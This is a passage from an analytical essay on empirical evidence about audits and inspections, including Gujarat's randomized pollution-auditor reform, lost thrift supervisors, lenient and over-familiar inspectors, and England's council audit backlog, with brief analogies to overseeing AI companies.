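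Karnataka's officials had a defensible reason to be lenient with doctors, since strict enforcement might have left some villages without one. A fifth of the health centers had a vacant doctor's post, and private hospitals were competing for the same people. Doctors and nurses at monitored centers were less satisfied with their jobs, and those centers ended up with about 3 percent fewer nurses, pharmacists and technicians. But the state could have dealt with this openly, for instance by requiring fewer days from doctors and enforcing that number, an option Dhaliwal and Hanna raise. Instead, it kept a rule of near-daily attendance while local officials expected doctors on about 16 days a month.

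### Why Gujarat's audits were worthless

In Udaipur and Karnataka, officials had good information but did not act on it. The pollution regulator in Gujarat did punish plants, sometimes by having their electricity cut off, but the audits it received were often false.

The audits began in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most of the plants in the later trial hired and paid a private firm to do it. The safeguards looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with specified degrees, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed none. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, but *Fighting Pollution with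 Data* (Pande and Datla, 2016) dates that limit to 2010, so it was too new for the trial to provide much evidence about it.

Plants still chose their auditors, and many wanted a clean report at the lowest price. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that remained under the old system during the trial paid 24,000 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. One veteran auditor told Pande and Datla that competing on price meant cutting corners.

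The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them. Dye manufacturers then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them. The court refused in 2010 and told the regulator to start using the reports. Until then, the regulator had reason to ignore the audits because they were poor, and its neglect gave plants less reason to pay for better ones.

It is less clear whether the audits decayed. The same veteran auditor said they had become a formality over time, but nobody measured their accuracy in the 1990s, so they may have been poor from the start. The Gujarat case does show that audits can be pro forma for years despite certification, workload caps and penalties that are severe on paper.

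### What changed when plants no longer chose the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives in a trial of 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, in and around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They applied new rules to about half of the plants, chosen at random, for two years.

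Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit, and in the first year it did not depend on the results. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

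In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the error would be (140 − 240) / 100 = −1. Dividing by the standard deviation let the researchers combine pollutants measured in different units into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

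To find out how bad the old system was, the colleges also checked plants in the control group without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just inside the limit, with 73 percent falling between 75 and 100 percent of it, while the back-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

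The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when the new rules applied, so better auditors can't be the reason for the drop. Some false reporting remained, and auditors still reported too many plants as just inside the limit for airborne particles.

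### What made the difference, and for whom

The plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they believe the extreme readings were real. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

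As the expected-penalty calculation would predict, the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases when a plant was over a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

The trial cannot show which of the new rules made auditors report more accurately, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but no control group received the other changes without it. Back-checks may also have helped, since auditors who had recently had an unexpected back-check at a control plant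 reported more accurately at control plants afterward.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that each rule would be weak without the others, which is sensible reasoning that the trial did not test. A higher fee alone would let auditors pocket the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Lenient auditors would still attract more business if there were back-checks but no random assignment. Randomly assigned auditors could not afford the sampling without an adequate fee.

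### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat did adopt part of the reform. In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and back-checks, but they needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Plants now pay a fixed fee. Software assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor the regulator's staff can pick one, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the trial researchers' own network.

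J-PAL's 2015 announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie, which funded the trial, found in its 2019 follow-up, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, that officials were still only reading the reports at their desks. Nobody was back-checking the audits by returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had started with the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle, but no official gave it a reason.

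This omission is serious because random assignment stops a plant from dismissing an honest auditor, but the plant can still pay a dishonest one on the side. Back-checks were the part of the package most likely to catch that.

The latest detailed evidence is a May 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). Its chapter *Other important issues* confirms that the regulator was still assigning auditors every year, and describes problems in a sample of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Some readings did not match those from the regulator's own inspections or from automatic monitors. Only six reports gave the plant's total emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. The regulator had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports. The state government replied that the legal limits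 apply to concentrations, not totals. That is a fair answer about the missing totals, but it does not explain the mismatched readings.

However, the CAG's sample is a poor test of the reform because it included power stations, refineries and cement works. Engineering colleges had always audited these plants, and the regulator had chosen those auditors even under the old system. Random assignment and fixed fees have lasted for years, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial's back-checks on private auditors, so it is unknown whether those auditors still report honestly.

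Meanwhile, the regulator was losing capacity. In 2018, the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. Between the fiscal years 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of industrial permits it oversaw rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analyzed rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. Even perfectly honest audits would be of limited use to a regulator without enough staff to follow them up.

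Pollution regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat model but did not adopt it. India's national environment ministry has since issued audit rules that are meant to supplement existing monitoring and that provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Whether working inspections reduce harm

Losing inspections matters only if they do some good when inspectors do their jobs. The best randomized evidence on this comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency chooses some employers in high-injury industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not picked. Relative to the comparison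 group, injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to go out of business.

The California study weakens the argument that inspections are merely a burden, but it doesn't show that more inspections are always worthwhile. The researchers in Gujarat also tested more frequent visits by government inspectors. According to a project summary on Grantome, a grant database, the extra visits improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. A regulator with a limited budget might gain more from making existing audits honest than from adding visits. Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from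 definitive".

The results in Karnataka were mixed. In areas served by monitored health centers, the share of babies with low birth weight fell by 4.6 percentage points, or about a quarter. But women there paid more to give birth and were about 7 percent less likely to know about the government benefits they were due. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the inconvenience of monitoring by charging extra or keeping benefits meant for patients. A narrow check can shift misconduct to behavior nobody measures, as it did in Burnat and Davidson's simulation.

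### How far the results carry

These trials were short. The Udaipur scheme collapsed within about 16 months, so a study that stopped after six months would have recorded a success. The Gujarat trial ran for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might have weakened later, for example if the people doing the back-checks had started colluding with the auditors.

Researchers also supply some of the commitment that ordinary regimes lack. In Gujarat they assigned the auditors, raised the money for the fees and arranged the back-checks. When the state took over, it kept the parts that software could run and dropped the part that required sending people to plants. A trial can therefore show that a design works when someone is committed to running it, but it can't show whether a government will keep that commitment.

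The settings are also very different from AI companies. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of auditors, and a second laboratory could repeat a pollution reading within days using the same standard method. There are only a few frontier developers, and an auditor may need months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should probably last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would also leave more time for collusion, a risk that none of these trials measured.

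## Natural experiments on lost, lenient and over-familiar inspectors

In a natural experiment, the researchers don't run the oversight, so their commitment can't keep it working as it may have done in Gujarat. The comparison is convincing only if the event that changed the oversight was unrelated to how the organizations were already behaving. An office move in 1983 meets that condition well, but studies of inspectors who return to the same site meet it less well because somebody decided to send them back.

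### The office that moved to Dallas

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, are American lenders that traditionally take deposits and lend them to home buyers. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them under a federal board in Washington. The bank for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, had been in Little Rock since 1932. Texans had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence declined. The board approved it in 1983, citing Dallas's airport, and the bank moved that September.

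Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure the effects of losing supervisors. The relocation packages were meager, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the eleven who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two were field agents. They split the district along the Red River and were together responsible for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

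Replacing the others was slow. The bank's president had warned before the move that supervisory skills were not "routinely available in any job market", and at the end of 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff cuts that discouraged recruitment. A separate group of examiners, who worked for Washington and checked the thrifts' books, lost fewer people, but examinations per thrift still fell by 28 percent in the year after the move. Many of the remaining examinations took part of a day instead of several days. In fiscal year 1984, 43 percent of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share.

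### Same rules, fewer supervisors

Congress had loosened the rules in 1980 and 1982, so thrifts everywhere could put more money into commercial property, construction loans and subsidiaries that did business the thrifts themselves could not. These investments were riskier than home loans, and few thrift managers had experience with them. Kandrac and Schlusche tracked their share of each thrift's assets. They studied only federally chartered thrifts, about 170 of them in the ninth district, because those followed nearly identical rules in every state. The calculation was

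effect = change in the ninth district − change elsewhere

For example, if the risky share rose from 10 to 17 percent in the district and from 7 to 9 percent elsewhere, the effect would be 5 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes national trends and any fixed difference between the districts. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have kept moving in parallel, as they had before the bank left Little Rock.

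The actual effect averaged between 3.3 and 5 points, depending on which local conditions Kandrac and Schlusche adjusted for, and reached just over 7 points by the end of 1985. That is a large change for thrifts that had held 9.8 percent of their assets in such investments in 1982. Thrifts' net worth averaged about 3.5 percent of assets by the mid-1980s, so modest losses on the extra loans could have bankrupted many of them.

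The ninth-district thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent more than others. Their own filings made them look safer because their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but that improvement came only from greater use of accounting devices such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those devices, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere.

The obvious rival explanation is the Texas oil and property boom. Neither Arkansas nor neighboring Missouri produced much oil, so Kandrac and Schlusche tested this explanation by comparing thrifts in those two states. They still found an effect of about 5 points. Leaving out Texas made little difference. The results were also similar when they used the neighboring Atlanta district, other oil states or individually matched thrifts as the comparison group.

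Kandrac and Schlusche then ran a placebo test, which looks for the effect in a group that should not show one. Commercial banks in the ninth district had different supervisors but could make the same risky property loans in the same towns, so a local boom should have tempted them too. Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift with the two most similar commercial banks and found no detectable rise in risky lending at those banks.

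This is still a single event in one district, so something else peculiar to its thrifts in those two years could have contributed. That is unlikely, because it would have to have affected Arkansas as well as Texas, spared commercial banks and begun when the supervisors left. The study can't separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations, because the move caused both.

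### The rescue and the bill

In early 1986, the chairman of the federal board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for six weeks. Many thrifts then got their first thorough examination in two or three years. A supervisor later testified to the Senate that the number of examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 figure. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

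The risky share stopped rising relative to other districts once the visiting inspectors arrived, even though they had no prior knowledge of the thrifts. Oversight that had nearly vanished could therefore quickly regain its effect on new risk-taking, at least with a large temporary force, but it could not undo the loans thrifts had already made.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. They projected the number of failures by measuring how strongly risky investments and weak capital predicted failure in the other districts, then applying those relationships to the extra risk in the ninth. By this estimate, the lapse raised a thrift's chance of failing by about 5 percentage points, compared with a failure rate of 26 percent elsewhere.

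Failures in the ninth district also cost more, by 30 to 48 percentage points as a share of the failed thrift's assets. One reason was that buyers were willing to take over fewer of the assets. Another was delay in closing them, since failed thrifts there were about three times as likely to have been below the legal capital minimum a year before they closed. The evidence on costs is weaker than that on risk-taking, because it compares districts only after the event, with no matching comparison from before it. But failed commercial banks in the same district were not unusually expensive, so local conditions probably don't explain the whole difference.

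Thrifts were especially dangerous to leave unsupervised because they had little capital to lose, new freedom to take risks and government-insured deposits. A company with more of its own money at stake might respond less to losing its supervisors. The thrifts' supervisors also left almost all at once, while most agencies lose staff gradually, so we can't simply scale the result down to estimate the effect of losing one inspector in ten.

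### Examiners who take turns

Inspectors who stay in their jobs may still apply the same rule differently. American banks with state charters provide a good test, because many of them alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small. Congress encouraged this in 1994 to spare banks two examinations in the same year. The rotation follows a set schedule, so a bank in poor condition is no more likely to get a federal examiner than a state one.

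Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that the two sets of examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Ratings run from 1 (the best) to 5, and a rating of 3 or worse means that the examiners have serious concerns. This is who made the changes:

| Change in a bank's rating | State examiners | Federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 38% | 62% |
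| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 31% | 69% |
| Upgrades | 55% | 45% |

Most examinations don't change the bank's rating, so the average gap between federal and state examiners is smaller than the table may suggest. A bank's first federal examination worsened its rating by about 0.07 points on average, and the state examination that followed improved it by about 0.05. The gap is still large, since switching from a state to a federal examiner moved the rating by about a third of its usual variation over time.

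The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), the state regulators' professional association, objected to an early draft. It said the ratings aren't independent because state and federal agencies discuss their findings even when only one of them leads an examination. That criticism is reasonable, but such discussions should make the ratings more alike, and the gap appeared anyway. The results also held when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger banks that the two agencies often examined together.

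CSBS also made a more serious objection, that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct, because state examiners may understand local conditions better. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were more likely to get into severe difficulty. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap went with a 40 percent higher likelihood. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures. Neither pattern proves that leniency caused the harm, because the rotation made the order of examiners effectively random but not how lenient each state was. The evidence that state examiners were more lenient is therefore stronger than the evidence that their ratings were wrong.

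The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs and lending. It was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. This is compatible with the Little Rock case, because having somewhat fewer examiners than neighboring states is very different from having two field agents in a district.

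In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues named industry capture as a partial explanation. In the 2013 version, they found no support for the claim that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. Examiners in lenient states were less likely to move into finance, perhaps because they were less skilled. As with the Moody's analysts, employers may have been hiring for competence.

Banks also prepared for the tougher examiners. Their reported costs and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal visit. This is a mild real-world version of the problem in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, where the auditee knew the schedule. This preparation also means the true gap in strictness could be wider than the ratings show.

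The rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2, most of them small, so the result may not apply to troubled or very large banks. But a state that depends on a local industry for jobs and taxes could face the same temptation in any field, including AI.

### Investigators who come back

Familiarity builds up over repeated visits, whereas a lenient examiner may have been lenient from the first day. Familiarity could therefore weaken a regime even if its staff, budget and rules never change. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, looked for this effect in FDA inspections of medical device plants. They linked 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 later product recalls.

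The risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57 percent higher after the third, than after the first. Good inspection results reliably predicted fewer recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but stopped doing so reliably as the investigator got to know it.

Earlier research had mostly counted the violations that inspectors reported. For example, Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that Florida restaurant inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations in the raw data. As with FDA's falling count at food plants, the difference could reflect cleaner restaurants or laxer inspectors. Recalls can help tell these apart, because a plant that had really improved should have fewer. Recalls are also hard to manipulate, as Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering, a trade magazine. They are an imperfect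 measure, though, because a company that looks harder for defects may recall more products.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* reports 3,197 first visits, 1,285 second visits and only 171 third visits in its online appendix. Third visits were under 4 percent of the total. The 57 percent figure is therefore based on much less evidence than the 21 percent figure, and the study provides very little evidence about investigators who return five or ten times.

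The appendix also reports that returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to conclude that a plant needed official action. If more recalls mean that conditions at the plants had worsened, this result suggests complacency, because returning investigators should have found serious problems more often. In the earlier formula for recorded violations, p would have risen while p × d stayed level, so d must have fallen.

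The main weakness is that FDA did not assign investigators at random. It may have sent the same person back to plants that were already in trouble, which would raise the number of recalls even if the investigator had not grown complacent. Ball and colleagues adjusted for past recalls, product type and company. The pattern remained both when they looked only at routine inspections and when they allowed for permanent differences between investigators.

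About three-quarters of the return visits came directly after the same investigator's previous one, and only these were associated with a higher recall risk. Return visits were associated with a lower risk when a colleague had inspected the plant in between. If troubled plants simply attracted familiar investigators, both kinds of return visit should have been associated with more recalls. But FDA could still have sent the same investigator back consecutively to the plants that worried it most, so the order of visits doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

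According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel. This projection comes from the same data and depends on the assumption that familiarity causes the recalls. FDA visits were often years apart, whereas an evaluator embedded in an AI company would be there continuously and could become familiar with its staff within months.

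### Experience helps, but familiarity may not

Rotation would be a poor remedy if it meant replacing experienced inspectors with beginners. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) separates experience in the job from familiarity with a site. It covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large private firm conducted between 2004 and 2009. Brands commission these audits to check whether their suppliers use child labor, lock fire exits, underpay workers or break other rules in a code of conduct.

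Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory by different teams. They found that teams reported fewer violations when

- one of the auditors had audited that factory before;
- the team had less experience at the auditing firm or less training in audit skills;
- all the auditors were men;
- the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, instead of the brand.

The benefit of experience shrank over the years. Managers at the firm said that auditors learn practical skills, such as how to detect child labor when the children are absent on the day of the audit. Most of the factory workers were women, and interviews suggested that they tended to speak more openly to female auditors, which may explain the result on gender. The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, in which auditors became more honest when plants no longer chose and paid them.

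These findings rest on reported violations, a weakness that Ball and colleagues avoided by using recalls. Short and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting for whether an audit was the factory's first, second or later one, since factories may improve with each audit. But the auditing firm chose the teams and may have had reasons to send certain people to certain factories. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews indicated that a supplier's record did not influence that choice, which makes the payment result somewhat easier to trust.

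A missed violation in this industry can be fatal. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. An AI audit would examine very different things, but it would also depend on employees' willingness to talk, so the choice of interviewer could affect what it finds.

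### Puerto Rico's well-timed audits

Even an accurate audit may change behavior only briefly. Puerto Rico's comptroller routinely audits the island's municipal governments and publishes the reports, some shortly before an election and others after it. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose reports came out shortly before an election, and their mayors were more likely to win another term. But the next audits of those municipalities found no less corruption than audits elsewhere.

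The lasting effect of a good report may have been on the mayor's reputation. In *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption*, an earlier version of the theory, Bobonis and colleagues (2011) point out that voters can't directly observe what a mayor does, so a mayor whose reputation has improved can get away with taking more in the following term. On this account, a timely audit leads corruptible politicians to behave well for a while and helps them stay in office, but does not replace them with honest ones.

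The comparison is valid only if the audit timetable decided which reports came out before an election and mayors could not delay damaging ones. Even if the timetable was arbitrary, the municipalities may have affected each other. *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), a follow-up study, estimates that reported corruption by mayors and vice mayors rose by 51 percent where two-thirds of the neighboring municipalities had a timely audit. If some municipalities with late audits reacted to their neighbors this way, the original comparison would exaggerate how much a timely audit reduced corruption.

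A less predictable schedule might have a longer effect. Brazil selects municipalities for audit by lottery, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* notes that mayors there don't know how likely a future audit is. Being audited could plausibly lead a mayor to expect another audit. In Puerto Rico the audits were routine, so a mayor had less reason to change expectations after one.

In this case the consequences came mainly from voters, who could act only at elections. A regulator that can impose a fine at any time does not have this problem. The closest parallel in AI would be a regime that relies mainly on publishing its findings, because a company could behave well until the report came out and benefit from the good result until the next one.

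## Official records of backlogs: how they form and what clearing them costs

Official records often count overdue checks year by year, so they are good evidence of how a backlog builds up. England fell behind on auditing its local councils because it had too few auditors. The FDA stopped most inspections of drug factories during the pandemic and had not returned to its old rate by 2023. American mining companies added to the backlog in mine safety cases by contesting their penalties.

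### How England ran short of council auditors

Nearly 500 local public bodies in England, mostly councils, police and fire authorities, must publish audited accounts every year. Until 2015 the Audit Commission, a national body, appointed their auditors and set the audit rules. Eric Pickles, the local government minister, abolished it and looked forward to "armchair auditors" taking an interest in council spending, as Local Government Lawyer recalled in *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government*.

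The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, describes in *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) how several organizations then came to share the commission's duties. From 2018/19, each local body appointed a private firm as its auditor, either directly or through a national scheme run by a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA). A government-commissioned review concluded in 2018 that nobody was looking for problems across the whole system.

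Audit fees fell even as auditors had more work to do. After the collapse of the contractor Carillion and other corporate failures, the accounting regulator expected more from auditors, especially on the value of property and pensions. Council finance staff found the extra work less useful than what auditors had done before. Many auditors left because they found council audits stressful and badly paid compared with other audits. Their replacements sometimes repeated work already done, and council staff had to explain things again.

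Senior people were even harder to replace. In 2021 a parliamentary committee warned of a "missing generation" of local auditors, because most of the partners qualified to lead these audits were over 50. Over about the next 18 months, 20 new partners registered, but the total rose only from 98 to 99, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023).

This is how many local bodies had audited accounts on time:

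| Financial year | Deadline | On time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | September 30, 2016 | 97% |
| 2016/17 | September 30, 2017 | 95% |
| 2017/18 | July 31, 2018 | 87% |
| 2018/19 | July 31, 2019 | 57% |
| 2019/20 | November 30, 2020 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | September 30, 2021 | 9% |
| 2021/22 | November 30, 2022 | 12% |

For 2022/23, it was 1 percent by the original deadline.

The delays began before the pandemic, which made them worse. The share of audits finished on time had already dropped to 57 percent by July 2019. The government had brought the deadline forward by two months in 2018, but auditors still finished 87 percent of audits on time that year, so the earlier deadline can explain only part of the decline.

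Late audits then delayed other audits. Firms usually audit hospitals first, then councils, then universities, and they can't fully plan one year's work until they have finished the previous year's. Missing a deadline also had few consequences for them. PSAA believed it had no power to write a delivery date into its contracts, and the firms worried more about falling short of professional standards than about finishing late.

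The ministry for local government used to treat a late opinion as a hint that something was wrong at that council. Once the backlog had made most opinions late, lateness was no longer informative.

In its 2022 tender, PSAA cut the weight of price in a bid's score to 20 percent, from 50 percent in the previous round, and told councils to expect fees to rise by about 150 percent. Three firms joined the market and two left, for a total of six. But the new contracts began with the 2023/24 accounts, by which time hundreds of older audits were overdue.

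### Clearing the queue with disclaimed opinions

The backlog grew to almost 1,000 audits, according to *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026) by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. In autumn 2024 the government responded with legal "backstop" dates. Local bodies had to publish all audited accounts up to 2022/23 by December 13, 2024, those for 2023/24 by February 28, 2025, and those for 2024/25 by February 27, 2026. There are a few exemptions, such as when an auditor is still considering a serious objection to the accounts.

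An auditor who hasn't finished by the backstop date normally issues a disclaimed opinion, a statement that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A qualified opinion is better because it gives assurance over most of the accounts. Either one allows the council to publish its accounts and counts toward clearing the backlog.

By that measure, the policy worked. *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*, the government's running record, shows that 84, 87 and 91 percent of bodies met the three backstops, respectively. By March 2026, 99 percent had published everything up to 2022/23. In *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* (McGovern, 2026), the minister for local government told Parliament that the backstops had "successfully cleared the backlog".

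The opinions themselves look much less healthy. These are PSAA's counts, which leave out pension funds:

| Opinion | 2023/24 accounts, at the backstop | 2023/24 accounts, a year later | 2024/25 accounts, at the backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 179 | 184 | 183 |
| Qualified | 13 | 13 | 48 |
| Disclaimed | 219 | 245 | 190 |
| Not delivered | 48 | 18 | 36 |

In each column, auditors attributed all but two of the disclaimed opinions to the backstop. For 2024/25, that is 188 opinions, or 41 percent of the bodies. McGovern's figure of about 45 percent is probably higher because it leaves out the undelivered opinions.

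The drop from 245 disclaimed opinions to 190 will probably shrink as late opinions arrive. Of the 31 opinions on 2023/24 that arrived after the backstop, 26 were disclaimed. If the 36 missing opinions on 2024/25 all arrive and follow the same pattern, the 190 would rise to about 220. The number of clean opinions has hardly changed. The rise in qualified opinions is more encouraging, since it means auditors can again vouch for most of the accounts at some councils.

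One disclaimed opinion tends to lead to another because each year's closing balances are the next year's opening balances. An auditor who can't trust the opening balances has to rebuild them before vouching for what happened during the year. The uncertainty also spreads to the national accounts, which combine the finances of more than 10,000 public bodies. In June 2026 the National Audit Office disclaimed the national accounts for the third year in a row, because 280 submissions from English local authorities were unaudited or had disclaimed opinions.

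The backstops still have a reasonable defense. Without them, auditors would have spent scarce time on accounts that were years out of date while newer ones became outdated too. Readers can also see from a disclaimed opinion that they have no assurance, whereas a pro forma audit could mislead them. And some of the lost work may not have been worth doing. PSAA (2023) called more proportionate audit requirements an "absolute pre-requisite" for a sustainable system, and the finance staff who saw little use in the extra valuation work would probably agree. But the backstops cut off unfinished audits regardless of how risky the councils were.

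The government aims for most bodies with disclaimed opinions to return to clean ones for 2026/27, and the backstop for those accounts is November 30, 2027. The next backstop, for 2025/26, is January 31, 2027. An independent review recommended a new regulator for local audit in September 2020. Ministers first planned to give a similar role to a proposed national audit regulator, but by 2022 that regulator's expected start had slipped to 2024 at the earliest. The government has since legislated for a Local Audit Office, though ICAEW still described its creation as "impending" in March 2026.

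### FDA's incomplete return to drug factories

The FDA has more freedom than England's council auditors to decide what to check. Each year it ranks more than 4,000 drug factories by risk, then inspects as many as its staff can. It paused most inspections in March 2020 and did only three abroad between then and October, according to MM+M's *The FDA's drug inspection backlog persists*. By the end of that fiscal year it had missed more than 1,000 planned inspections, Healthcare Purchasing News reported in *FDA's future inspection plans need to address issues presented by COVID-19 backlog*.

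FDA resumed normal domestic inspections in July 2021 and began to resume foreign ones in March 2022. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counts 1,671 inspections in fiscal year 2019, 365 in 2021 and 1,065 in 2023, which is 36 percent fewer than in 2019. Inspections in India fell from 305 to 9 and recovered to 212, while those in China fell from 167 to 17 and recovered to only 90. China had 487 factories that FDA could inspect, so the average gap between visits would be more than five years at the 2023 rate, compared with about three at the 2019 rate.

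FDA replaced some visits with reports from European regulators whose inspections it accepts as equivalent. It used about 100 of these reports for factories in the regulators' own countries in 2019 and almost 200 in 2023. Counting them as inspections reduces the overall drop from 36 percent to about 29 percent.

The pandemic can't explain all of the decline in foreign inspections. They had generally been falling since fiscal year 2016, partly because FDA had fewer investigators, according to an earlier GAO report. Vacancies then rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Between October 2021 and June 2024, FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 investigator posts and lost 105. The hiring did not restore the pool's capacity, because a new investigator typically needs two or three years of experience before inspecting alone abroad. In June 2024, 36 percent of the pool lacked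 that experience. Seven of the nine posts in the China office were vacant, as were four of the seven in India.

Of the people who left the pool, 61 percent took other jobs within FDA. Officials said travel was the biggest reason for leaving. One investigator spent 41 hours in transit to reach China for a Monday inspection. Accepting European reports may have made the job less attractive, because it removed many trips to Europe and left a larger share to India and China. FDA considered having investigators travel less but made no plan to do so, because it would then miss its inspection goals. GAO replied that the loss of experienced staff was already causing FDA to miss them.

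The backlog also left FDA less time for the factories that ranked as most dangerous in its model, because inspectors were visiting a growing number of factories that had gone five years without an inspection or had never had one. For fiscal year 2024, FDA planned shorter inspections at some low-risk factories so that it could do more inspections overall. Like the English backstops, this saves time by accepting less assurance, but FDA used risk to choose where to accept less.

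GAO's staffing figures end in June 2024, before the 2025 staff cuts, so they are a poor guide to how many experienced drug investigators FDA has now.

### How mining companies lengthened their own queue

An American mining company could make its overseer's backlog grow, whereas a council or a drug factory can do little to affect its own overseer's. The company had the right to contest every citation and penalty before an independent review commission, and each contested case stayed open until the commission resolved it.

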